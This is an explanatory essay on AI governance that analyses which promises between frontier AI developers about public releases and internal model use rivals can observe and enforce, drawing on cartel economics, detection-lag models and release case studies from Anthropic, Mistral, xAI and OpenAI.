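# Public releases and hidden internal use: which commitments between AI developers can be checked

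## What rivals can see of each other's models

An AI developer is a company that trains frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the best-known examples. Developers compete with one another, and they also promise to hold a model back for some months, give it only to certain users, publish it in full, or restrict what their own staff do with it. The first three promises concern release, which means making a model available to anyone outside the company. The last concerns internal deployment, which means using a model for real work inside the company that built it.

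Customers, journalists and competitors notice when a new model appears, so a promise about release looks easy to check. A promise about internal use looks nearly impossible to check because the work happens on the company's own machines. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists market entry, user reports, researchers' analysis, media coverage and scrutiny by competitors as sources of information about models with outside users. It lists none for purely internal use, where outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

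How much rivals can see of a model depends on the stage it has reached. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in early 2026, is a good example because most of its stages have known dates.

### From training to open weights

Outsiders can see little of a model while it is being trained. In the system card for Mythos Preview (the document a developer publishes with a model on its tests, abilities and risks), Anthropic mentions a web crawler that site owners can recognise, and contract workers who compare and probe its models' answers. From this, a competitor would learn only that Anthropic was training a model, which it presumably assumed already. The details are commercially sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) includes early knowledge of a new training run among the things a developer would not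 want competitors to have.

Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to give some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. Staff had also used Mythos Preview's predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, before it was finished. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) quotes Anthropic's account that several snapshots were in provisional internal use late in training and that more and more staff adopted them. The end of training and the start of use are therefore not clearly separated, and any promise that counts days from "the end of training" needs to define that date.

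Anthropic gave the model to external testers, including government organisations, and to some customers. Everyone else first had a chance to learn of it on 26 March, 30 days after internal use began, when Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accidentally left a draft blog post about the model in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed that the model existed, called it "a step change", and said that early-access customers were already trying it. The detection lag is the time between a breach, or any other hidden event, and the moment outsiders learn of it. In this case, its length depended on a storage misconfiguration.

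The leak shows that Kwon and Casper's "nothing" is a little too strong, but it revealed only a name and a claim about how capable the model was. The start date of internal use is public because Anthropic printed it in the system card.

Anthropic announced access for selected partners on 7 April with *Project Glasswing* (2026), a programme that gave the model to organisations defending important software. This is staged access, a release that starts with selected users or limited functions and may widen later. The launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which also train their own models, and participants could reach the model through Anthropic's services or through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. At this stage, Google and Microsoft could use the model for defensive security work only, while OpenAI, which was not a launch partner, had to rely on what Anthropic published.

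The partner list also shows how far an outsider can check a promise to limit access. Anthropic named eleven launch partners besides itself and described the rest only as "over 40 additional organizations", for a total of more than 51. If Anthropic had promised a rival to give access to no more than 60 organizations, the rival could not have told from these figures whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

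The word "release" is also ambiguous. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had decided to release Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, but also wrote in a footnote that the model had not been released. Both uses of the word are reasonable. Under the definition above, the model had been released by late March at the latest, when customers outside the company had it. Two developers who had promised each other "no release before June" could disagree about whether these events broke that promise.

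Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. When a developer does put a model on general sale, a rival can buy access the same day and run whatever tests it likes. But the rival is testing the product, which can be weaker than the model behind it. For example, according to Anthropic's later system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 has filters that detect cybersecurity tasks and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Tests of Fable 5's hacking skills therefore give roughly the older model's results, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

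A developer can deliberately widen the gap between the models it releases and those it uses internally. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) expected developers to keep their largest models and sell cheaper, distilled versions (smaller models trained to imitate the large ones), partly because selling the large models would let competitors distil them too.

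The last stage is open weights, where the developer publishes the model's trained parameters. Anyone can then run or study a copy without permission, and the developer cannot recall the model. A developer that broke a promise not to publish could not hide or undo the breach.

Each step toward open release lets rivals learn more about what a model can do, but even with open weights, nobody outside the developer can see how many copies it runs on its own machines or what those copies are doing.

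### Two definitions of internal deployment

This matters for the term "internal deployment", which people use in two ways.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use almost the same words, but add that the system must be functioning and performing tasks, which separates deployment from development. Pistillo notes that this exclusivity can end when the product launches or last for the model's whole life.

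Charnock and colleagues reject the word "exclusively" in defining internal deployment. They count a model as internally deployed if the developer uses it on *privileged tasks*, even if the public can also use it. They define these as tasks that materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure, and list AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining core infrastructure. For models that only the developer can use, they prefer the term "unreleased models".

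The definitions agree on the central case and come apart at the edges:

| Case | Stix and colleagues; Kwon and Casper | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model writes training code | internal deployment | internal deployment |
| Released model writes training code | no | internal deployment |
| Unreleased model drafts letters for the personnel department | internal deployment | no |
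| Released model drafts the same letters | no | no |

The second row has the largest consequences for disclosure. Anthropic says it used Claude Opus 4.7 substantially in-house before launch. Suppose every developer had to file an internal-use risk report (a periodic report on its safeguards and the risks of the models it uses internally), and Anthropic's engineers kept using Opus 4.7 to write training code after the launch. Under the exclusive definition, Opus 4.7 would drop out of the report on launch day, even though the engineers' work hadn't changed. Under the privileged-task definition, it would stay in, and Anthropic would still have to answer the questions that Charnock and colleagues want answered: which tasks the model does, how long it runs without a human steering it, and what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.

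If the exclusive definition is taken literally, Mythos Preview stopped being internally deployed when the first outside customer logged in, even though almost nobody else had heard of it at the time. Some versions of the definition allow limited outside access. Pistillo cites one, from Acharya and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that leaves room for a few external experts.

The exclusive definition still has an advantage, since outsiders may be able to check where its boundary lies. Once a model is on general sale, the exclusivity has plainly ended. Under the wider definition, only the developer can see whether a given piece of work counts as a "privileged task". That definition covers information that matters more for safety, but it makes it harder to tell whether the developer has left something out.

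As defined at the start, "internal deployment" below means using a model for real work inside the company, whether or not the model has been released. The term "unreleased model" is used where a point applies only to models that have not been released.

### Why a rival cares about internal use

AI developers can't ignore the models their competitors use internally, because those models can be used to build and test further AI models. This is called AI research automation.

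Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model lets a developer's researchers work 1.5 times as fast, and the developer keeps it in-house for four months. In that time it does six months' worth of research, while a rival of equal size without such a model does four. A speed-up factor *s* over *T* months gives a lead of (*s* − 1)*T* months of work before any customer has seen a product. If the developer uses the lead to build an even better research model, *s* rises and the next round starts from further ahead. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because choices made inside the company shape which products appear later, and when.

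Stix and colleagues give reasons why a developer might deliberately lengthen *T*. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable labour, so using a model to automate their work could become worth more than selling access to it. The developer also has reason to keep its best tools from competitors if the first company to reach some level of capability might take most of the market. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) likewise argues that selling models that can do the work of software engineers and researchers gives competitors the means to catch up.

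These arguments concern incentives, and there is less direct evidence. The most striking is a September 2026 post by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, quoted in *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026). He wrote that the GPT-6 Astra model was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before general availability, and that productivity had risen so much that OpenAI brought some plans forward by six months. This is one employee's post about his own company's model in launch week, and the plans seem to have been for products, so the claim shouldn't be read as six months of research progress. Still, an insider said openly that the period of exclusive use was very valuable.

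Field, Douglas and Krueger asked AI researchers whether developers would release models capable of AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten thought developers would keep these models internal and four thought they would deploy them publicly. This is a forecast from a small group, and the interviews also identified reasons why such models might be released or become known. Developers need revenue, insiders leak milestones, and companies like to boast about capabilities. In 2025, for example, OpenAI announced a model with gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, months before it planned to release the model.

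### The claim in three parts

A proposal that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made in late 2026 shows how much depends on what rivals can see. According to Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Amodei suggested legislation that would impose a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer could use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel, a podcaster who writes on AI, likes the idea and would also require the model to have been publicly available for at least 90 days before the developer uses it to build a successor. Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public*, argues for a similar rule that would let developers use only publicly released models for their internal research.

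Patel's condition would give outsiders a date to check and a model to test. It would not help them find out whether engineers had quietly used the model to work on its successor before the 90 days were up.

Proposals like these rest on a general claim that promises about release are self-enforcing and promises about internal use cannot be. This claim combines three questions, and their answers may differ.

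1. **Are release promises really visible?** General release and open weights are hard to miss. Limited access is a different matter, as the unnamed Glasswing participants show, and so is any promise whose wording leaves "release" undefined. A promise to publish a model at some later date adds another problem, since until the date arrives there is nothing to see.

2. **Does visibility make them self-enforcing?** A commitment is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because the others would notice a breach and answer it at a cost greater than the gain, with no court needed. Noticing is only half of that. The argument from repeated games, in which today's cheating costs you tomorrow's cooperation, also needs a rival who is able and willing to respond. Where the parties do want a court or regulator, it matters whether a breach is merely *observable*, so that the other party can see it, or also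 *verifiable*, so that the other party can prove it to a third party.

3. **Is internal use really invisible?** Here it helps to ask separately about a model's existence, its abilities and its use. News of existence gets out fairly often. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. Abilities sometimes show in published results: according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, which relays Mills's report, an unreleased OpenAI model helped generate proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems. Use is the hardest of the three to see. Business Today also relays that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for a recent model in order to strengthen security. That is just the sort of restraint a rival would want to know about before showing any itself, and a rival who read about it would have had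 little beyond Anthropic's word to go on.

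## When a commitment between rivals enforces itself

If two AI developers promise each other restraint and no court will enforce the promise, each will keep it only while doing so is in its interest. Economists worked out decades ago when such promises hold, largely by studying price-fixing cartels. Cartel members usually can't sue each other for cheating because the agreement itself is illegal.

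*A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Telser, 1980) holds that a party ends an agreement if and only if its immediate gain from stopping exceeds the expected present value of its gains from continuing. No outsider enforces the agreement, so the only penalty for cheating is the loss of future cooperation.

A rival can't impose that penalty until it notices the cheating. Stigler (1964) put this at the centre of his account of why cartels fail. The members want to keep prices high together, but each can win customers by quietly offering a discount, and the others have to work out from indirect evidence whether someone is undercutting them. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares their problem to a dice game. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds but loses 40% may just be unlucky after 50 rounds, but should suspect the die after 1,000. AI developers get few rounds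 in which to tell cheating from bad luck, since even a busy rival releases only a handful of frontier models a year.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies cartels whose members never find out for certain whether a rival cheated. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price could mean that someone cheated or that demand was weak. The firms deter cheating by no longer limiting their output for a while whenever the price drops too far, whatever the cause. If they ignored low prices, every firm would cheat. Price wars therefore break out even when nobody has cheated.

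For AI developers, the equivalent of a low price is a rival's model that arrives earlier or performs better than expected. The rival may have broken a promise about internal use, or its researchers may have had a good idea.

### The condition for two developers

Suppose each developer earns *R* a month while both keep the promise. A developer that cheats earns *T* a month until its rival finds out, which takes *L* months (the detection lag). After that, both abandon the promise and the cheater earns *P* a month. (In the earlier speed-up example, *T* was a number of months.) Assume *T* > *R* > *P*. Developers care less about later months, so a payoff next month counts for *d* times the same payoff now, with *d* below 1.

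Keeping the promise forever is worth *R*/(1 − *d*). Cheating is worth *T* for the first *L* months and *P* from then on, which comes to [*T*(1 − *d*^*L*) + *P d*^*L*]/(1 − *d*). Restraint holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Rearranging gives

*d*^*L* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9. The right-hand side is then 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is 0.53 and 0.9^7 is 0.48, the commitment enforces itself with a detection lag of six months but not seven. Keeping the promise is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 with a six-month lag and 30.9 with a seven-month lag.

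Now suppose the cheater keeps part of its lead after its rival finds out, so that *P* is 2.5 instead of 1. The right-hand side rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8. Only two months are tolerable, because 0.9^2 is 0.81 and 0.9^3 is 0.73.

Detection may also be a matter of luck, with some chance *q* each month that a leak or a careless remark gives the cheater away. *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of an AI race, uses a similar set-up: an unsafe developer runs a risk of discovery at every step. In the two-developer case, restraint holds if

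*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)(1 − *d*)/(*d*(*R* − *P*)).

This gives a monthly chance of discovery of 11% when *P* is 1 and 44% when *P* is 2.5. At 11%, discovery takes nine months on average, which is longer than the six-month limit for a fixed lag. But the cheater can't count on having nine months, and an early discovery would do it a lot of harm.

False alarms of the kind Green and Porter describe weaken the agreement further. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance that a developer wrongly concludes its honest rival has cheated, and that this ends the agreement for good. Cooperation is then worth less because it may end even if neither developer cheats, so the threat of losing it deters cheating less.

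| Illustration (*T* = 5, *R* = 3) | *P* = 1 | *P* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest tolerable lag, *d* = 0.9 | 6 months | 2 months |
| Longest tolerable lag, *d* = 0.97 | 22 months | 7 months |
| Lowest monthly chance of detection, *d* = 0.9 | 11% | 44% |
| The same, with 5% false alarms a month | 21% | 69% |

The results depend heavily on *d*. A value of 0.9 means that a payoff a year away counts for only 28% of a payoff today, which would be very impatient for an ordinary company. But *d* also reflects the chance that the race will be over by then. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) notes that if AI progress is very rapid, development may be more like a game played once than a repeated one, which gives developers less reason to cooperate. Someone who expects the race to be settled within two years should use a low *d*.

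A more detailed model leads to a similar limit on the lag. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms each choose how fast to advance while safety research moves forward at a fixed, slower rate *g* (the maximum speed is 1). Getting ahead of safety exposes both firms to a disaster that would end their profits. Each firm sees the other's progress only after a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. The result depends on how dangerous racing is:

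- If the danger is low, the firms can't sustain a safe pace at any lag.
- If it is intermediate, they can sustain one only up to a maximum lag.
- If it is high enough, they can sustain one at every lag, because racing is too dangerous to be worth it even for a firm that nobody is watching.

The intermediate case has the same logic as the simple condition. A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can react, and keeps that lead once both are racing. If the safe pace is half the maximum and the lag is four months, the cheater ends up two months of full-speed work ahead. This lead is the reason for trying a higher *P* in the illustration.

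Fudenberg and Koh probably understate the problem for internal use. Their model assumes that a new capability brings no profit until the firm deploys it, and that having better AI doesn't speed up the firm's research. If a developer uses unreleased models to automate AI research, those models can help it extend its hidden lead during the lag.

### Four kinds of promise

When a developer sells a model before the promised date, its rival notices at once. But the cheater keeps earning *T* until the rival responds, so *L* has to include the rival's response time as well as the detection lag. A rival with a finished model in reserve can release it within days, but one that needs another seven months to finish its model can't deter the breach in the first illustration.

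Staged access fits the version with a monthly chance of detection. Suppose a developer gives a model to more customers than it promised, and each extra customer has a 1% chance each month of revealing this to the rival, independently of the others. Twelve extra customers produce a monthly chance of just over 11%, which is enough for the first illustration. The second requires 59 extra customers. A rival would probably catch a developer that ignored the limit, but a developer that exceeded it by three or four customers would face little risk. The exact limit therefore matters less than it seems to during negotiations.

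A developer that breaks a promise not to publish a model's weights gains *G* once, on the day it publishes, and then loses the benefits of cooperation on later models. This is the simplest case of Telser's rule, and restraint holds if *G* is no more than *d*(*R* − *P*)/(1 − *d*). With the numbers above, the limit is 18 when *P* is 1 and 4.5 when *P* is 2.5. A developer that put a model on sale too early could withdraw it, apologise and start again, but once the weights are public, the promise about that model can no longer be kept, and the rival can only threaten to respond in some other area or on a later model. The rival's obvious response, publishing its own weights, might add to the harm that the promise was meant to prevent.

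With internal use, both *L* and *P* are likely to be high. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview for 30 days before the press found out. That delay would fit within either limit for *d* = 0.9, but a rival checking a promise about use would also have needed to know which jobs the model was doing. A breach may also end before anyone could detect it. If developers adopted a 90-day wait of the kind Amodei suggested, and detection took six months, the cheater would have finished breaking the rule three months before its rival found out. The rival could still abandon the agreement for the next model, but by then the cheater would have used the model's work in its research.

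### Seeing a breach is not enough

A rival also has to be willing to respond, and its response has to hurt the cheater. The condition above assumes that a return to racing does so because *R* is larger than *P*, which isn't always true. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which a developer earns 1 per round if both act safely, 2 if neither does, and 2.4 if it acts unsafely against a safe rival. Threatening to abandon safety doesn't deter cheating in this game, because both developers earn more when neither acts safely than when both do. No detection lag is short enough to satisfy the condition, since its right-hand side is 3.5 and *d*^*L* can't exceed 1.

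Over a whole race, the payoffs change because unsafe developers build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who always act safely can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance of avoiding that loss. Players are therefore better off if both act safely once the chance of loss passes about 13%. Developers who disagree about how dangerous the race is may also disagree about whether they can punish each other at all.

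The threat also has to be credible, since a developer that responds to a breach by racing raises the danger for itself. Fudenberg and Koh find that the threat is credible in the intermediate case, because once one firm races, the other does best by racing too. When racing is dangerous enough, a firm may do better by slowing down even if its rival doesn't, so carrying out the threat would be foolish. In their model, the lack of a credible threat does no harm here because neither firm wants to race. It could do harm if one developer thought the danger was high and the other thought it was low, because the cautious one would have good reason not to retaliate and the other might know that.

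The longer a pause in AI development lasts, the less time a rival may have to respond if the other side breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that have paused development, one of them six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that secretly resumes work can move faster the longer the pause has lasted. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position, but after two years it would need only 5.7. In the paper's example, the countries can sustain the agreement only while the time left to respond is at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that after about 19 months. The inputs come from a scenario, so the dates aren't forecasts. The mechanism would also apply to companies, so a six-month delay in detecting a violation might be tolerable in the first year of a pause but far too long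 in the third.

Gan also finds that if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, its initial catch-up time drops from 12 months to 4.4, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

### How limits on release can push competition inside

A promise that covers only releases leaves developers free to compete in other ways. They may put more effort into models that nobody outside the company can see, which is called the substitution effect.

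Computing power is the simplest channel. As Gan points out, serving customers, building better models and safety research all use the same chips. In Gan's full-speed scenario, a developer puts 50% of its computing power into improving its models and 5% into safety, which leaves 45% for customers. Suppose a promise to delay a new model frees a third of the customer share, and the developer moves all of it to research on better models. The research share rises from 50% to 65%. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of its computing power, so work on the next model would go about 14% faster while the public kept using the old one.

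A promise to delay releases can also lengthen the detection lag, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model is the time between building a capability and deploying it. If two developers promise to wait an extra three months before every release, they add three months to that lag, unless they also tell each other what they have built. This checkable promise about releases would then make it harder to sustain an uncheckable promise about the pace of development.

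Some forces work against this effect. A developer that delays a product also delays the revenue that pays for chips, and a longer wait before any sale makes the next model less valuable to build. How strong the effect would be in practice is an open question, but it should be weakest where developers depend on sales to fund their research, and strongest where a model is worth more for the research it can do than as a product. Askell and colleagues make the related point that companies that agree to stop competing on how little they spend on safety may still compete on research and development.

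### Can seeing a rival's position speed up a race?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) concludes that better information can make things worse, whereas it has always helped in the cases so far. In the paper's model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses how careful to be on a scale from 0 to 1. A team's score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of care is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. *Enmity*, from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds another team winning. At 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

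Take two teams with an enmity of 1 and set *μ* at 2. Their formulas give these results:

- If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, both take full care and the risk of disaster is zero.
- If each team knows only its own ability, the risk is 33%, because weak teams cut corners in order to stay in the race.
- If both know everything, the risk is 42%. The stronger team can see exactly how close the other is, and cuts its safety whenever the gap is small.

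Present-day developers know a good deal about their own models, so the relevant change here is from private to shared information. Sharing doesn't always add risk. With enmity and *μ* both at 0.5, the same formulas give a risk of 78% when each team knows only its own ability and 67% when both know everything. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and ability matters little, and to keep their knowledge private when enmity is high or ability matters a lot.

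Judging by its title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* agrees with their main result. A developer that learns it has fallen behind may cut corners that it would not have cut had it not known.

The most important reply is that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of care only once. Nobody can make a promise, catch a breach or respond to one, so information can't help enforce an agreement as it can in a repeated game. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can observe each other and react, and a shorter lag makes restraint easier to sustain. The two results are compatible because information about who is ahead can tempt developers to race, but can also deter them if they have an agreement they could lose by racing.

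Secrecy can get in the way of building trust and reaching agreements, as Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote. *AI race*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that spreading the idea that ignorance is safer might encourage a culture of secrecy. Rivals also guess and spy, so secrecy doesn't leave them as ignorant as the zero-risk case assumes. In the role-playing games described in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players regularly stole model weights or research secrets, and the victims often found out only near the end.

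The kind of information developers share also matters. A statement such as "We have not used the new model for AI research this month" lets a rival know whether a promise still holds, while a benchmark score shows how good the model is. Neither reveals much about the other. Armstrong and colleagues' argument is a strong reason not to share scores, but a much weaker reason not to share evidence of compliance. In practice the two are hard to separate, because an inspector who checks what a model is doing will usually learn something about what it can do.

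### What developers could show one another

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argue that without regulation, companies need ways to show one another that they are following agreed norms. They suggest that companies publish the principles that guide their decisions, explain their release decisions, let outsiders visit, and open individual systems to detailed scrutiny. Most of these measures would reveal a company's policies or finished systems to a rival. Only visits would bring an outsider near day-to-day internal use, and a visitor would have to know what to look for.

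They also warn that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping an agreement, which leaves the others without a clear violation to respond to. This problem differs from Stigler's, because two developers could have complete records of each other's work and still disagree about whether debugging a training script counts as "AI research". Askell and colleagues recommend increasing openness in small steps, so that each step puts less at risk and either side can stop if the other does not reciprocate.

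Self-regulation may still need outside enforcement. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants, is one of the best-known successes of self-regulation. It has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, and Askell and colleagues suggest that this may be because a government regulator can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose real sanctions.

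Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose a scheme built around tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain work and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They describe four versions, which rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers to pause, a single auditor that tests several developers' models, or a legal requirement. The choice of version affects the detection lag. A failed test is an internal event, so under a simple agreement the other developers depend on each developer to report its own failures, just when it has the most to lose by reporting. A shared auditor would know the result directly. Members of at least one price-fixing cartel solved a similar problem by hiring an international accounting firm to audit their sales reports. An auditor of AI developers would have a harder job, because after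 a failed test it would also have to find out whether engineers had really stopped using the model.

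## The record of public promises about releases

Promises about releases should be the easiest for developers to hold each other to, because a rival can usually see a new model on the day it comes out. But developers made almost all the promises below to the public and rarely to one another, so these cases are better evidence of how quickly outsiders notice a broken promise than of how a rival would respond to one.

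### Two promises to publish weights

Mistral, a French developer, opened a preview of its Mistral Large 4 model on 6 October 2026. Customers could send requests to the model, but it stayed on Mistral's machines. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, Mistral promised in the announcement to publish the weights by the end of the month. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* and La Nación's *Así es Mistral Large 4* (2026), which drew on AFP and Reuters, gave a more exact date, 27 October.

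Mistral published the weights on 29 October on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In *Welcome Le Chonk*, merve (2026), one of the site's contributors, announced their arrival the same day. The release came two days after the 27th and two days before the end of the month, so whether Mistral was late depends on which date counts. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, judged that it had met the deadline. That seems fair, since Mistral's own announcement gave only the end of the month and Journal du Net described the 27th as a plan. Although a two-day difference hardly matters to someone waiting for a free model, it could matter to a rival that had agreed to hold back its own model until the same date.

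The published model also differed from the one in the preview. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that Mistral had spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28%, by Mistral's own measurement, to 41%. This change was an improvement, but a promise to "publish the weights" would also have covered a weaker version. A rival could detect a downgrade by running the same tests on both versions, as long as it had tested the preview while it was still available.

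Mistral has kept a specialised version from public release and provides it to selected partners, such as the security company Orange Cyberdefense, according to news.at. Mistral never promised to publish everything it had built.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX, gave vaguer dates and missed one of them. At the launch of Grok 3 in February 2025, xAI planned to publish its earlier models once the new one was mature. Musk expected Grok 3 to reach that point in a few months, according to Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk claims new Grok-3 model outperforms OpenAI and Google rivals*. xAI published Grok 2.5 six months later, in August. Musk then wrote that Grok 3 "will be made open source in about 6 months", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*.

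Musk's August pledge to open source Grok 3 pointed to a release in February 2026. On 8 February, he only repeated the pledge, answering "Yes" to a question about making the model openly available. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) nevertheless treats this answer as fulfilling the pledge. *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3*, a summary of an online discussion, treats the date as missed and describes Grok 3 as available mainly through proprietary services. xAI may have published the weights since then.

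Ordinary users noticed the missed date without any special access. They couldn't say exactly which day xAI broke its promise, because "about 6 months" could mean seven. The only visible consequence was complaints from some users. Grok 3 was a year old by then, and xAI's competitors had little reason to mind if it stayed private.

### Easy to confirm and impossible to undo

A rival can confirm that a developer has published a model's weights by downloading the files, running them, and comparing the answers with those of the version the developer sells. According to Stanciuc, the compressed version of Large 4 runs on four of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. Few individuals own those chips, but another developer would have plenty. A developer can't fake this kind of release for long, because thousands of people will notice if the model doesn't work or performs far below its advertised level.

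A public release is hard to undo. xAI's Hugging Face page for Grok 2 lists 7,813 downloads in a single month and 18 models that people have made from Grok 2: seven trained further, one merged with another model, and ten compressed. xAI could delete the page, but it couldn't delete the copies on other people's computers. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, told Journal du Net that cutting off access is much harder once copies of the weights are all over the internet, which he presents as an advantage for customers.

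A developer keeps some control over a released model through the restrictions in its licence. Mistral published Large 4 under its own variant of the MIT licence, one of the most permissive software licences. According to news.at, users may train the model further and use it commercially, but they need a separate licence from Mistral to offer it as a service. Cornelißen found these terms more generous than many people had feared.

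xAI's terms for Grok 2 are stricter. According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, they prohibit people from using the model to develop or train other large AI models.

Mistral and xAI have both given up control of the weights of Large 4 and Grok 2, and rely on their licences. Mistral has a good chance of catching a company that breaks its rule by selling access to Large 4, because the company has to attract customers, and Mistral can find it the same way they do. xAI has almost no chance of catching a competitor that downloads Grok 2 and uses it to generate training data, because this happens privately inside the competitor's company.

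### Who gets access, and on what terms

OpenAI made the first well-known attempt at staged access with GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter version because it worried about misuse. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, OpenAI changed course in May and began publishing larger and larger versions, ending with the full model in November. Anyone could see which versions were out.

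OpenAI kept to its staged release, but this achieved less than it might have because other people could build similar models, some of which were available by November 2019. The Decoder quotes Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, who thought in 2019 that the work was too easy to replicate for the staged release to be very useful, but that it might set a useful precedent. The people building alternatives had no agreement with OpenAI, so they broke no promise by going ahead.

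Anthropic's partner programme for Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, had many more terms. The Decoder lists most of them, and they vary a lot in how far an outsider could check them:

| Term | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| No general release for now | Anyone |
| Access for eleven named partners | Each partner, for itself |
| Access for more than 40 other organisations | Only Anthropic has the whole list |
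| Use for defensive security work only | The partner, and Anthropic as far as its usage records show |
| Up to $100 million in usage credits | Anthropic, and each partner for its own share |
| $4 million in donations to open-source security groups | The groups that receive the money |
| A price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits run out (a token is a word or part of a word) | Any partner that pays |
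| New safeguards on an Opus model before any wide release of models like Mythos | Anyone can check the order of the launches, but mostly Anthropic knows whether the safeguards were good enough |

A competitor outside the programme, such as OpenAI, could check the first term fully and the last partly. It would probably care most about the term on defensive use, since Google and Microsoft were both partners. If engineers at either company had used Mythos Preview to improve their own AI, OpenAI would have had no obvious way to find out.

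Even Anthropic might find that term hard to enforce from its records, because defensive security work often looks like an attack. Stanciuc notes, for example, that some of Mistral's customers use Large 4 to probe their own applications for ways in. The model does much the same work when someone probes another person's application.

Anthropic also gave no specific timeline for general release, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. This made the promise hard to break, because Anthropic couldn't be late, and if it had released the model in May, it could have said that the safeguards were ready.

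In September 2026, OpenAI sold GPT-6 Astra widely but kept the full cyber functions for a small group of testers. The version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. A rival can check part of this by buying access and sending such requests. If the model answers them, OpenAI has broken its promise or its filters have failed, and the rival knows within hours. The rival can't see who the testers are, how many there are, or what they do with the unrestricted version.

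Competitors may have good reason to notice these limits, because they can sell to the customers who are left out. Guillaume Lample, a co-founder of Mistral, told Journal du Net that some customers have little or no access to closed models and so can't use them to defend themselves. Mistral offers these customers a model that they own and can use without limit. During the preview, Mistral monitored access and automatically blocked malicious requests, but it can't monitor a copy that runs on a customer's machines. In Mistral's own tests, the published model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests.

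Anthropic and OpenAI limited access, and their rival Mistral used the limits as a sales argument. Mistral had promised neither of them anything, so this wasn't cheating. But it shows that a developer can lose customers by visibly holding back when its competitors haven't agreed to do the same.

### Access that leaves little public trace

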